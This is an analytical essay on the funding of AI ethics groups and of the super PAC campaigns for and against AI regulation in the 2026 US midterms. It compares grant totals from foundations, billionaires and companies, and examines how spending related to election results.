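The pluralist argument is about variety, and the number of donors may not measure it well. Effective altruists have argued over whether critics can dismiss billionaires' judgment because of a conflict of interest. One side said this would make intellectual progress impossible, since anybody can allege a conflict. For example, a humanities professor who attacks billionaire philanthropy could be accused of trying to please left-wing colleagues. The other side answered that a conflict matters more when outsiders can check less. They can judge a chess move without knowing the player's motives, but they have more reason to consider a politician's motives, because the politician may be voting on secret information. Billionaire philanthropists are in between, because they publish some of their reasons and keep others private.

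The critic in that exchange found the charge of bias against policies hostile to capitalism unconvincing when aimed at any single billionaire, including Moskovitz, but stronger when aimed at billionaires as a class. Arithmetic supports this distinction. Suppose 50 rich donors decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of funding some neglected idea. The chance that at least one funds it is over 99 percent, which is why pluralism works so well for things like stem cells. If the idea threatens large fortunes and each donor's chance falls to one in a thousand, the chance that anyone funds it is about 5 percent. No individual donor's refusal is suspicious, since nearly all donors turn down nearly everything, but the idea will probably go unfunded.

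Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about whether billionaires are so alike. One thought they were mostly socially liberal and much closer to effective altruists than the public is. Another cited the Koch brothers and Sheldon Adelson as counterexamples, and said the only study he knew of had found billionaires much more conservative than the country on economic issues. Both could be right, in which case rich donors would offer a wide variety of views on drugs, abortion or animal welfare, but much less variety on how to tax wealth.

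AI policy involves both kinds of issue. Rich people disagree about whether AI might kill everyone and whether states should regulate it, and they fund both sides. They have more in common on who should own the most powerful systems and how much of the profit workers or the public should get. Some of their money does reach people who challenge them on these questions, as with Omidyar's grant to the AFL-CIO's technology institute. But a union that wants a large share of AI companies' profits would be unwise to rely on those companies' owners for money.

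Replacing billionaires with professors or government officials would not remove the problem, because each group has blind spots about its own institutions. The critic in the exchange said this about professors. A pluralist should therefore want different kinds of funder, including some whose money doesn't come from a large fortune. The first union or membership group large enough to employ its own AI researchers would add more variety than yet another technology billionaire.

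## Who funds AI ethics groups

The symmetry objection is right that AI ethics groups depend on large grants, but living billionaires supply less of the money than it implies. Four of the best-known groups are Gebru's institute DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in systems such as face recognition. Of their grants whose amounts are public, roughly two thirds came directly from the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

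A search for these grants by the groups' names will miss many of them. A new group often has no tax-exempt status of its own, so an established charity, called a fiscal sponsor, takes the money on its behalf. DAIR's early grants went to the charity Code for Science and Society. AI Now's went to New York University and later to the charity Aspiration, and the Algorithmic Justice League has had at least three sponsors. Foundations also publish the amounts they have approved, often for two or three years at a time, rather than the amounts they have paid so far.

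### Four groups and their grants

DAIR raised $3.7 million in initial funding, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. At its launch in December 2021, it named MacArthur, Ford, Kapor and Open Society as its funders. The MacArthur Foundation's grant list, *Code for Science and Society*, shows that MacArthur gave $1 million. The Rockefeller Foundation added nearly $200,000 in March 2022, which it announced in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). That leaves about $2.5 million from Ford, Kapor and Open Society combined.

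Ford and MacArthur then continued to fund DAIR. MacArthur gave another $450,000 in 2023 and $800,000 in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). Ford approved $1.1 million in August 2023 (*Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*) and $1.25 million in April 2025 (*General Support*). Three months later, Ford gave another $1 million (*Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*) for an initiative that helps African startups that make language software, so not everything DAIR receives pays for criticism of AI companies. Spread over their terms, the two foundations' 2025 grants come to about $1.5 million a year.

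AI Now's early money was similar in size. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University* page lists $1.5 million in general support over a little more than four years, starting in 2017, and several small grants for symposiums and workshops. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists another $1.5 million in 2017 from Luminate, one of Omidyar's organizations. It lists this grant twice, probably by mistake, since the date and amount are identical.

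Four Ford Foundation grants to the AI Now Institute total $1,442,500, less than the $2 million that the MacArthur Foundation announced for AI Now in February 2026 to expand its work on national security. Ford gave $250,000 in October 2017 for a staff position on civil rights (*For the AI Now Institute*) and another $250,000 in 2019 (*Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program*). It gave $575,000 over 2023 and 2024 (*Core support for AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*) and $367,500 in November 2025 (*General support for research*).

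Data & Society publishes its funders year by year but not the amounts. The MacArthur Foundation does publish amounts, and the grants listed in its *Data & Society Research Institute* total $4.76 million between 2014 and 2024. The largest was $1.4 million over three years, or about $467,000 a year. Grantable, a site that compiles tax filings, puts Data & Society's 2024 revenue at $5.9 million, so a grant of that size would cover about 8 percent of that year's income. Data & Society lists 16 funders for 2024, including the National Science Foundation, so some of its money comes from taxpayers.

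The Algorithmic Justice League depends more visibly on the Ford Foundation. Ford's first grant, *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*, was for $212,000 in June 2019. Ford added $121,330 the following April, $1.33 million in August 2023 and $710,144 in October 2025. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave $400,000 in 2023, and the MacArthur Foundation $250,000. Two earlier MacArthur grants, listed in the foundation's *YarnLabs*, totaled $70,000 and partly paid for the team to attend the Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about its work. By July 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy had counted at least $1.9 million for the group from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla, a total that includes some of the money listed above.

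Here are the published grants in millions of dollars, including those from Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations that began paying for this work in 2026:

| Group | Ford | MacArthur | Humanity AI | Other published grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR (2021–2026) | 3.35 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.70, including Ford's part of the launch money | 8.80 |
| AI Now (2016–2026) | 1.44 | 3.59 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 7.03 |
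| Data & Society (2014–2026) | Amounts not public | 5.26 | 3.00, for a project it leads | Amounts not public | 8.26 |
| Algorithmic Justice League (2019–2025) | 2.37 | 0.32 | None in the first round | 0.40 | 3.09 |

The amounts in the table total about $27 million, but the true figure must be much higher. Data & Society's income in 2024 alone was more than a fifth of the $27 million. The table also leaves out support for AI Now from Open Society, Mozilla and others.

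### Microsoft's early grants

Some groups that now criticize big technology companies have taken money from them. Data & Society began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, according to the institute's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). Microsoft and its research division were the only funders that year. Other companies soon began contributing, including Samsung's startup accelerator in 2014. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017, though the institute's founder, danah boyd, continued to work at Microsoft Research.

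Since January 2020, Data & Society has checked each donor against a written policy. It refuses money from donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values, or whose support might make people doubt its independence. It also refuses gifts from donors who won't identify themselves to it, but it will keep a donor's name from the public. The policy doesn't ban company money, and the 2024 donor list includes a technology ethics lab that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame.

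The AI Now Institute, which has operated independently since mid-2022, has a stricter rule. It takes no money from corporate donors, "including the tech industry we aim to hold accountable", though it used to. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a website critical of left-leaning nonprofits, lists Microsoft Research and Google's DeepMind among the institute's past funders. The profile gets AI Now's founding date wrong by ten years, but for the funders it cites AI Now's own page as of June 2024.

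Groups that turn down company money depend more on foundations. Sarah Myers West, who helps run AI Now, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that industry was shaping academic research on AI so heavily that funders had to support groups trying to hold companies accountable. When DAIR started, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, called for research "free from corporate constraints". A critic can fairly say that Gebru and West have swapped one set of rich patrons for another. But Ford doesn't sell AI systems, so DAIR can publish a damaging study of face recognition without attacking its funder's product.

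### The joint funds

Foundations have also pooled their money, or at least announced it together, and the largest funding figures on the AI ethics side come from these joint efforts. The figures include both pledges and grants, so it helps to follow one fund from start to finish.

Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund that January. According to GeekWire, Omidyar's organization and Reid Hoffman pledged $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta $1 million each. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later reported $26 million in donations for this project. An evaluation published by the Knight Foundation (2022) found that the project had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, or roughly 85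 percent of the original pledge. That share seems respectable, since a fund also has running costs.

The MIT Media Lab announced that $5.9 million of the fund's $7.6 million first round went to the two university centers, at Harvard and MIT, that anchored the fund. AI Now also received money from the fund at some point, so adding the fund's total to AI Now's income would count some of Omidyar's money twice.

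In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten philanthropies, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and the Omidyar Network, would work together on AI that serves the public. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported both that they would invest at least $200 million and that they had already invested $200 million and had not said how much more they would spend. If the second version is right, people who call this a $200 million pledge are treating old grants as new ones.

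Six of those ten philanthropies then joined Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in October 2025 with a promise of $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. According to the MacArthur Foundation, each foundation makes its own "aligned" grants, and a charity called Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund. It is hard to tell how much of the money in the aligned grants is new. For example, MacArthur had funded AI Now since 2016 and might well have given it something in 2026 without Humanity AI.

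That $2 million for AI Now was part of $10 million in aligned grants from MacArthur, which also included $500,000 for Data & Society. The pooled fund made its first awards on May 12, 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organizations, including AI Now and DAIR. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI.

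That makes $8 million. The other $10 million in the headline was for a competition that had not started. Humanity AI (2026) opened it on September 10 to American nonprofits with community-led projects, and applications closed on October 21. MacArthur's aligned grants and the first pooled grants together come to less than 4 percent of the $500 million. Other members have presumably made aligned grants too, but most of the money is still only planned. The five years have barely begun, so nobody has broken a promise.

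Not all of the money will go to AI ethics groups. The first ten recipients included the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI. The Partnership began with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, and it still takes company donations. The same fund supports AI Now, which refuses such donations, and an organization that technology companies helped to set up.

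### How much of this is billionaire money?

Omidyar and Hoffman best fit the description, as living donors with technology fortunes. Together they pledged $20 million of the $27 million AI ethics fund in 2017, which makes it a very good example of technology billionaires paying for AI ethics. Omidyar gives through several organizations, so a long list of funders can include him more than once. Data & Society's list, for example, includes both the Omidyar Network and Luminate.

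Omidyar has faced much the same accusation as Moskovitz did in Politico's story about the Horizon fellows. According to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Daily Wire accused him of using AI Now and other groups he funded to place people in the Biden administration's regulatory agencies. The Federal Trade Commission did appoint three people from AI Now in November 2021. But by then MacArthur's published grants to AI Now were slightly larger than those from Omidyar's Luminate, so the appointments are weak evidence of his power in particular.

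The Kapor and Siegel foundations are family funds with living donors. Mitch Kapor made his money from the Lotus spreadsheet program, and David Siegel co-founded Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades using computer models. Siegel is a billionaire and Kapor may not be, but the difference hardly matters to someone who objects to rich technologists choosing which research gets done. Open Society's money came from George Soros's hedge fund, and his son Alexander now chairs the organization, so it also belongs with the living donors, though it is much older than the Omidyar Network.

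Ford and MacArthur fit the description badly, since trustees now control those fortunes, which came from cars and insurance. But the Ford Foundation's endowment is $16 billion, more than most living billionaires have, so the complaint about unaccountable power applies to it too. (The endowment's investments are another matter.)

The Packard and Hewlett foundations fit more than one of these categories, because they are old endowments with money from a technology company, Hewlett-Packard. Mozilla is a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, and much of that company's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine. "Billionaire money" is therefore the wrong label for Mozilla's funding, and "Big Tech money" would be closer, even though Mozilla funds groups that want to be independent of Big Tech.

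Of Humanity AI's ten founders, only the Omidyar Network and Siegel's fund clearly spend a living billionaire's money. Kapor's fund also has a living donor but is a less clear case, and Mozilla's money comes from its browser. The other six, Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Packard, Doris Duke and Lumina, spend from endowments. The announcement gave only a combined total for all ten, so it doesn't show what share came from the Omidyar Network and Siegel's fund.

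The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2023 that technology billionaires were more likely to fund beneficial uses of AI, while foundations without technology money concentrated more on its dangers. This may explain why AI ethics groups rely so much on old foundations. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for example, had announced a $148 million program to help young scientists use AI, more than five times the total of the published grants in the table. Omidyar and Moskovitz are exceptions. Omidyar funds both kinds of work, and Moskovitz has given far more than any of these foundations to people who think AI is dangerous.

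AI ethics groups depend on large private funders, some of whom are billionaires. The objection's second premise, that all three camps depend on billionaires' money, therefore needs rewording for these groups.

### The difference in scale

The funding looks less symmetrical in amount. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety work in 2025, about 13 times the total published grants to all four AI ethics groups over more than a decade.

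This comparison is unfair to Coefficient because it sets a whole field against four organizations and omits many of those four organizations' grants. Humanity AI, whose pledge averages $100 million a year, is a better match. Coefficient committed three and a half times as much in 2025 and expects to commit more than ten times as much in 2026. Excluding Humanity AI's grants for arts and schools would raise the ratio, while including its member foundations' other AI grants would lower it. Coefficient's figures are also commitments, so some of the money has yet to be paid out, but a commitment to a chosen recipient is firmer than Humanity AI's five-year target.

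People in the AI ethics camp are right that the AI safety side has much more money, though not every safety program is large. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, 15 times what DAIR raised from five funders. The first group of Horizon fellows cost nearly $3 million, slightly less than DAIR's launch.

Funders of AI ethics work also see their money as small beside the industry's. Anamitra Deb of the Omidyar Network told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that "Philanthropy is just a drop in the bucket" compared with the technology platforms and AI companies. Moskovitz could make a similar point, since even $1 billion is small compared with what those companies invest.

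A group that receives less money can be just as dependent on its donors. Ford and MacArthur account for at least 64 percent of DAIR's published funding, not counting Ford's share of the launch money. If both left, DAIR would be in serious trouble, however much Coefficient's grantees receive. The difference in amounts matters more to the complaint about power over public decisions, because $351 million can pay for far more researchers and advisers than a few million can.

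### Funders in both camps

Some donors pay for both AI safety and AI ethics, so it is harder to describe the dispute as one set of billionaires against another. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) gives a clear example in EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab started by researchers who wanted an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. The lab studies how AI systems reach decisions and maintains datasets for training them, on a budget of under $3 million a year. Both Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network have given it grants, as have two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

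People who fear losing control of AI want to know what happens inside a model, and so do people who suspect a model of racial bias. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the lab's annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Grants from Moskovitz and Omidyar may have helped the lab refuse.

The Packard Foundation, a founder of Humanity AI, has also funded work close to the safety camp. Packard's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce the risks of AI. Hewlett has funded CSET as well as the 2017 ethics fund and Data & Society. The camps also sometimes want the same thing from a regulator. The Omidyar Network helped petition California's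 attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which Encode and the Midas Project were also criticizing.

In 2024 Omidyar's network took a stake in Anthropic, with the stated aim of helping the company keep its ethical commitments. Moskovitz therefore isn't the only donor in this debate to have invested there.

The two camps' funding still differs. The shared grants are small, and Packard's $450,000 is about an eighth of 1 percent of what Coefficient committed in 2025. But anyone who argues that Moskovitz's money taints everything it funds would have to include EleutherAI, and then explain why Omidyar also gave the lab a grant.

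### Money from OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a newer funder, draws its wealth directly from an AI company. It is the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI and owns a large block of its shares. In September 2025, it launched a $50 million fund for community groups. It gave $40.5 million to 208 organizations that December and later awarded the remaining $9.5 million, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that a second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits in October 2026.

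These two rounds are more than 12 times as large as Humanity AI's first pooled grants, but the recipients do different work. Those the foundation highlights include a legal aid office in California, a jazz workshop in Nashville and a newsroom in Honolulu. Most of those highlighted want to use AI to search their archives, translate documents or reduce paperwork. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's products or none. Even so, money for nonprofits to explore how AI can help them is more likely to increase AI use than to pay for an investigation of OpenAI.

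Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025 that foundations should pay for safety testing before rushing to fund AI adoption, and that they were pushing nonprofits to put efficiency ahead of their missions.

The new money has also reached an older foundation that supports AI's critics. On October 14, 2026, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a joint $50 million program for organizations that help city governments use AI, with grants of $500,000 to $2 million. Rockefeller had paid DAIR in 2022 to document how AI harms marginalized groups. Rockefeller can reasonably do both, since one of the earlier projects it wants to expand, a flood warning system in Rio de Janeiro, has little in common with face recognition. Applications closed on November 29, so in early December this money, too, was promised but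 not yet paid.

AI Now may need to define its ban on corporate donors more clearly if the OpenAI Foundation offers it a grant. The foundation is legally a charity, not a company, but its money comes largely from shares in OpenAI.

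## Who funds the campaigns against AI regulation, and what they won in 2026

Marc Andreessen, who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023, later became one of four people who paid for most of the largest campaign against state AI laws. In the essay, he argues that an economy can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He says rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He also claims that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, because he expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics.

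This is a serious argument against rules that would keep a useful medical system off the market for years. It is much weaker against a law like California's SB 53, because a company can publish its plan for catastrophic risks without delaying much.

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen helps fund, says it wants one national framework for AI "with strong and smart guardrails". Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told the news site NOTUS (2026) that economic growth, national security and America's place in the world all depend on leading in AI. At its launch the group also warned that China would dominate the technology. A company usually sells the same model in every state, so fifty different laws could mean fifty sets of paperwork, which Google can afford more easily than a startup can. The campaigners could also argue that it would be undemocratic if California's rules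 ended up governing a model that everyone uses, because Texans would have to live with a law they never voted on.

NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Two attempts in Congress to limit those laws failed in 2025 because of opposition from both parties. Someone can want a single national law and still oppose cancelling state laws before Congress has written a replacement.

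### Four donors and $75 million

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and said it had $100 million behind it. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, lists its backers as Andreessen's venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

Four of these backers gave far more than the rest. By the end of 2025, Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money. The four gave $75 million in total. Conway gave $500,000, Lonsdale's company $250,000 and Perplexity $100,000, so the four supplied about 99 percent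 of what the network's super PACs had raised from outside donors. The symmetry objection's second premise, that each camp depends on billionaires' money, needed rewording for AI ethics groups, but it fits this campaign very well.

Leading the Future passes much of its money to other committees. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republicans. Building the Future, which began running advertisements in mid-October 2026, supports candidates who favor data centers. There is also a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Such a group can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and criticize her record on AI. If it avoids phrases like "vote for" and "defeat", it only has to tell the IRS once a year how much it raised in total. In September 2026, Moore reported that a nonprofit backed by Andreessen and Brockman, presumably Build American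 AI, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states. Counts of super PAC spending leave all of that out. (The network has also paid more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.)

Meta runs its own committees. In the same week that Leading the Future launched, Meta announced that it would spend tens of millions of dollars through a super PAC for California candidates who want lighter regulation of technology. It later added the American Technology Excellence Project for races in other states. State legislatures have passed most of the AI laws that companies complain about, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes committees on both sides of the regulation debate spending heavily in those races. Meta's money belongs to its shareholders, so it isn't a billionaire's gift like Andreessen's,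 but the difference is reduced by Mark Zuckerberg's control of a majority of the company's votes.

### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its methods from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto has been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023. The method is to raise far more money than a single-issue group normally has, use it to attack a few critics, and give smaller amounts of support to many friendly or possibly friendly candidates in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry's issue.

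Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When he lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Other lawmakers hear such claims, and a representative who believes this one may drop a crypto bill before the industry has spent any money in her district. Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with it over the attack on Brown in an angry email to Andreessen, Horowitz and others. But about a year later he gave the same amount to their AI campaign.

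### Public First and Anthropic's money

Supporters of AI regulation built a rival network a few months after Leading the Future launched. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found it. Its central organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group that funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. Leading the Future has much the same structure.

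Most of the traceable money comes from Anthropic and people who work in AI. Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to Public First PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave that committee more than $2 million. The OpenAI employees were helping the opponents of a network funded by their company's president. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found the same split in San Francisco, so calling either side's funds "OpenAI's money" is misleading.

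*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that its money not pay for elections. But by early November the nonprofit had sent $24.3 million to its three super PACs. If the condition covers all $40 million of Anthropic's gifts, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom Public First Action does not have to name. If it covers only part of the gifts, Anthropic may have paid for much of the election work. Either way, the condition matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover staff and issue campaigns, which frees other donors' money for candidates.

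In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In October, it reportedly put another $3 million behind Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress in San Francisco, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026).

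So the people who want AI regulation have a very large corporate donor too. Someone who objects to Brockman's gifts because he runs an AI company has to object to Anthropic's as well, or explain why it matters that Anthropic is asking for stricter rules. (What either would gain from its preferred laws is a separate question.)

### Why the published totals differ

News stories about this money use figures from $50 million to $250 million, and most of them are right about something.

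| Figure | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | January 2026 | What Leading the Future says it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised in the second half of 2025 |
| $50.3 million | January 2026 | Gifts to Leading the Future's main committee in those six months, from its official filing |
| Over $50 million | June 2026 | Election spending by AI super PACs on both sides |
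| Over $180 million | September 2026 | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors on both sides to super PACs and nonprofits |
| $50.7 million | October 2026 | Spending on primaries by Leading the Future's and Public First's networks |
| $79 million | November 2026 | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $250 million | November 2026 | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs combined |

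Adding these figures together would count the same dollars repeatedly, because donations, cash on hand and spending show the same money at different stages, as White explains in *Tech Influence Watch*. Transfers between committees also cause double counting, on a smaller scale. The tracker's total of $80.8 million for Leading the Future's super PACs includes $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the main committee and again when that committee passed it to Think Big.

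The $125 million is the hardest figure to match to records. Leading the Future said that $70 million of it was left at the end of 2025. By then, its three super PACs had reported raising about $51 million from donors and still had about $50 million. That leaves $74 million outside the super PACs, of which only $20 million was on hand. Build American AI may have spent a lot of the other $54 million. But some of the $125 million had probably been pledged but not yet paid, since Andreessen and Horowitz didn't make their second gifts until February.

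Koltai says election filings show the same $125 million coming from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. That doesn't fit the accounts of the committee, Leading the Future, which had paid out about $52 million by early November. If it had taken in $75 million, it should have had about $23 million left, and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. If it had taken in $125 million, it should have had about $73 million left.

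Which side spent more depends on whether one race is counted. In June, the publication Transformer counted nearly $28 million in election spending by "pro-safety" groups and $22 million by "pro-innovation" ones (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*), which surprised people who thought the industry side was richer. But $19 million of the pro-safety money went to one candidate, Alex Bores, and $8 million of the industry money went to defeating him. Without that race, the industry side spent more, about $14 million to $9 million.

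Leading the Future's network had spent $37.6 million on races by the tracker's latest count, a little under half of the $79 million that all AI super PACs had spent. Most of the rest came from Public First and its allies, so the two sides probably spent similar amounts directly on federal candidates. In July, Axios found safety groups far behind in fundraising, but Leading the Future put only about half of its super PAC money directly into races.

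All committees' post-election reports, covering the period up to November 23, were due on December 3. They should change the spending totals only a little, because super PACs have to report each large advertising purchase within a day or two. The reports matter more for identifying donors, because super PACs had until December to file a full report naming those who gave in the last two and a half weeks before the vote.

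### The race for New York's 12th District

The biggest fight was in Manhattan, where many Democrats were running to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. One was Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future made him its top target. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, the small policy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, Bores was polling in single digits at that point.

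Leading the Future spent just over $8 million attacking Bores, more than a fifth of its network's spending on candidates in the whole election. Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the count, and smaller pro-safety groups brought the total supporting him to about $19 million. The often-quoted $21.3 million for and against Bores includes only the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million adds the smaller groups. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, gave $10 million to support another candidate, Micah Lasher. Outside groups put more than $40 million into the race. Sataua (2026) calls it the most expensive House primary of the cycle in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

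Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies involved that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backs a moratorium on building data centers.

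Calvin told Axios that backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes" of the seat, and he thought it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). There was probably some backlash, but Calvin's account leaves out the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf. Lasher was expected to win anyway, and the attacks that made Bores famous ran in the same months as the ads praising him, so the result doesn't show which of them raised his vote.

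Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That attention may be worth something to people who want AI laws, but spending $19 million was probably not the cheapest way to get it.

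### November

After the primary, Leading the Future became cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network held $34 million. Its total eventually reached about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) reported that donors were leaving. The most likely reason for the caution is that AI had become unpopular. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI.

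The one big exception was South Carolina, where the network supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Sataua puts its spending there at $4.8 million, and later entries in White's tracker bring it to $5.2 million. AI super PACs spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7.

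White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and Sataua list other close races with AI money in them. These seven include all the ones where either main network spent more than $250,000 and the result was clear within a day or so:

| Race | Candidate helped by Leading the Future | Candidate helped by Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Graham (R), $4.8 million | None | Andrews (D) |
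| Montana 1st District | Flint (R), $590,000 | None | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Buckhout (R), $509,000 in her primary | None | Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th District | Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | None | Ricketts (R), about $270,000 | Ricketts (R) |
| Colorado 8th District | None | Rutinel (D), $600,000 against his opponent | Rutinel (D) |
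| Alabama 2nd District | None | Marques (R), $960,000 in his primary | Figures (D) |

Leading the Future's candidates won one of these four contests, and Public First's won two of four. In Florida, the only race where the two networks backed opposing candidates in the general election, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress. Guessing that every Democrat would win would have given the right result for seven of the eight bets in the table, all except Ricketts. The main Republican committee for Senate races did far worse than any AI group. Only 3 percent of its $345 million backed winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, while all of its Democratic counterpart's money did. These rates are poor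 evidence of how persuasive each committee's advertisements were.

Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Future of Life Institute similarly responded to the Senate results by announcing that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*). But Stan also notes that most of the Republicans backed by either side lost.

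Voters expressed their views more clearly in ballot measures on data centers, which carried no party labels, and rejected the data centers in 40 of 41. This is good evidence that people don't want data centers nearby, though the reason may be electricity bills as much as AI safety. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a survey Rogelberg cited in June. By November, 56 percent of respondents in a Wall Street Journal poll called data centers a key issue in their vote for Congress, according to In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. Concern may have grown, but people also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it alone.

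In July, Leading the Future's spokesman had described a different aim, saying it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Supporting candidates in safe seats serves that aim as well as supporting any others. Yet even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

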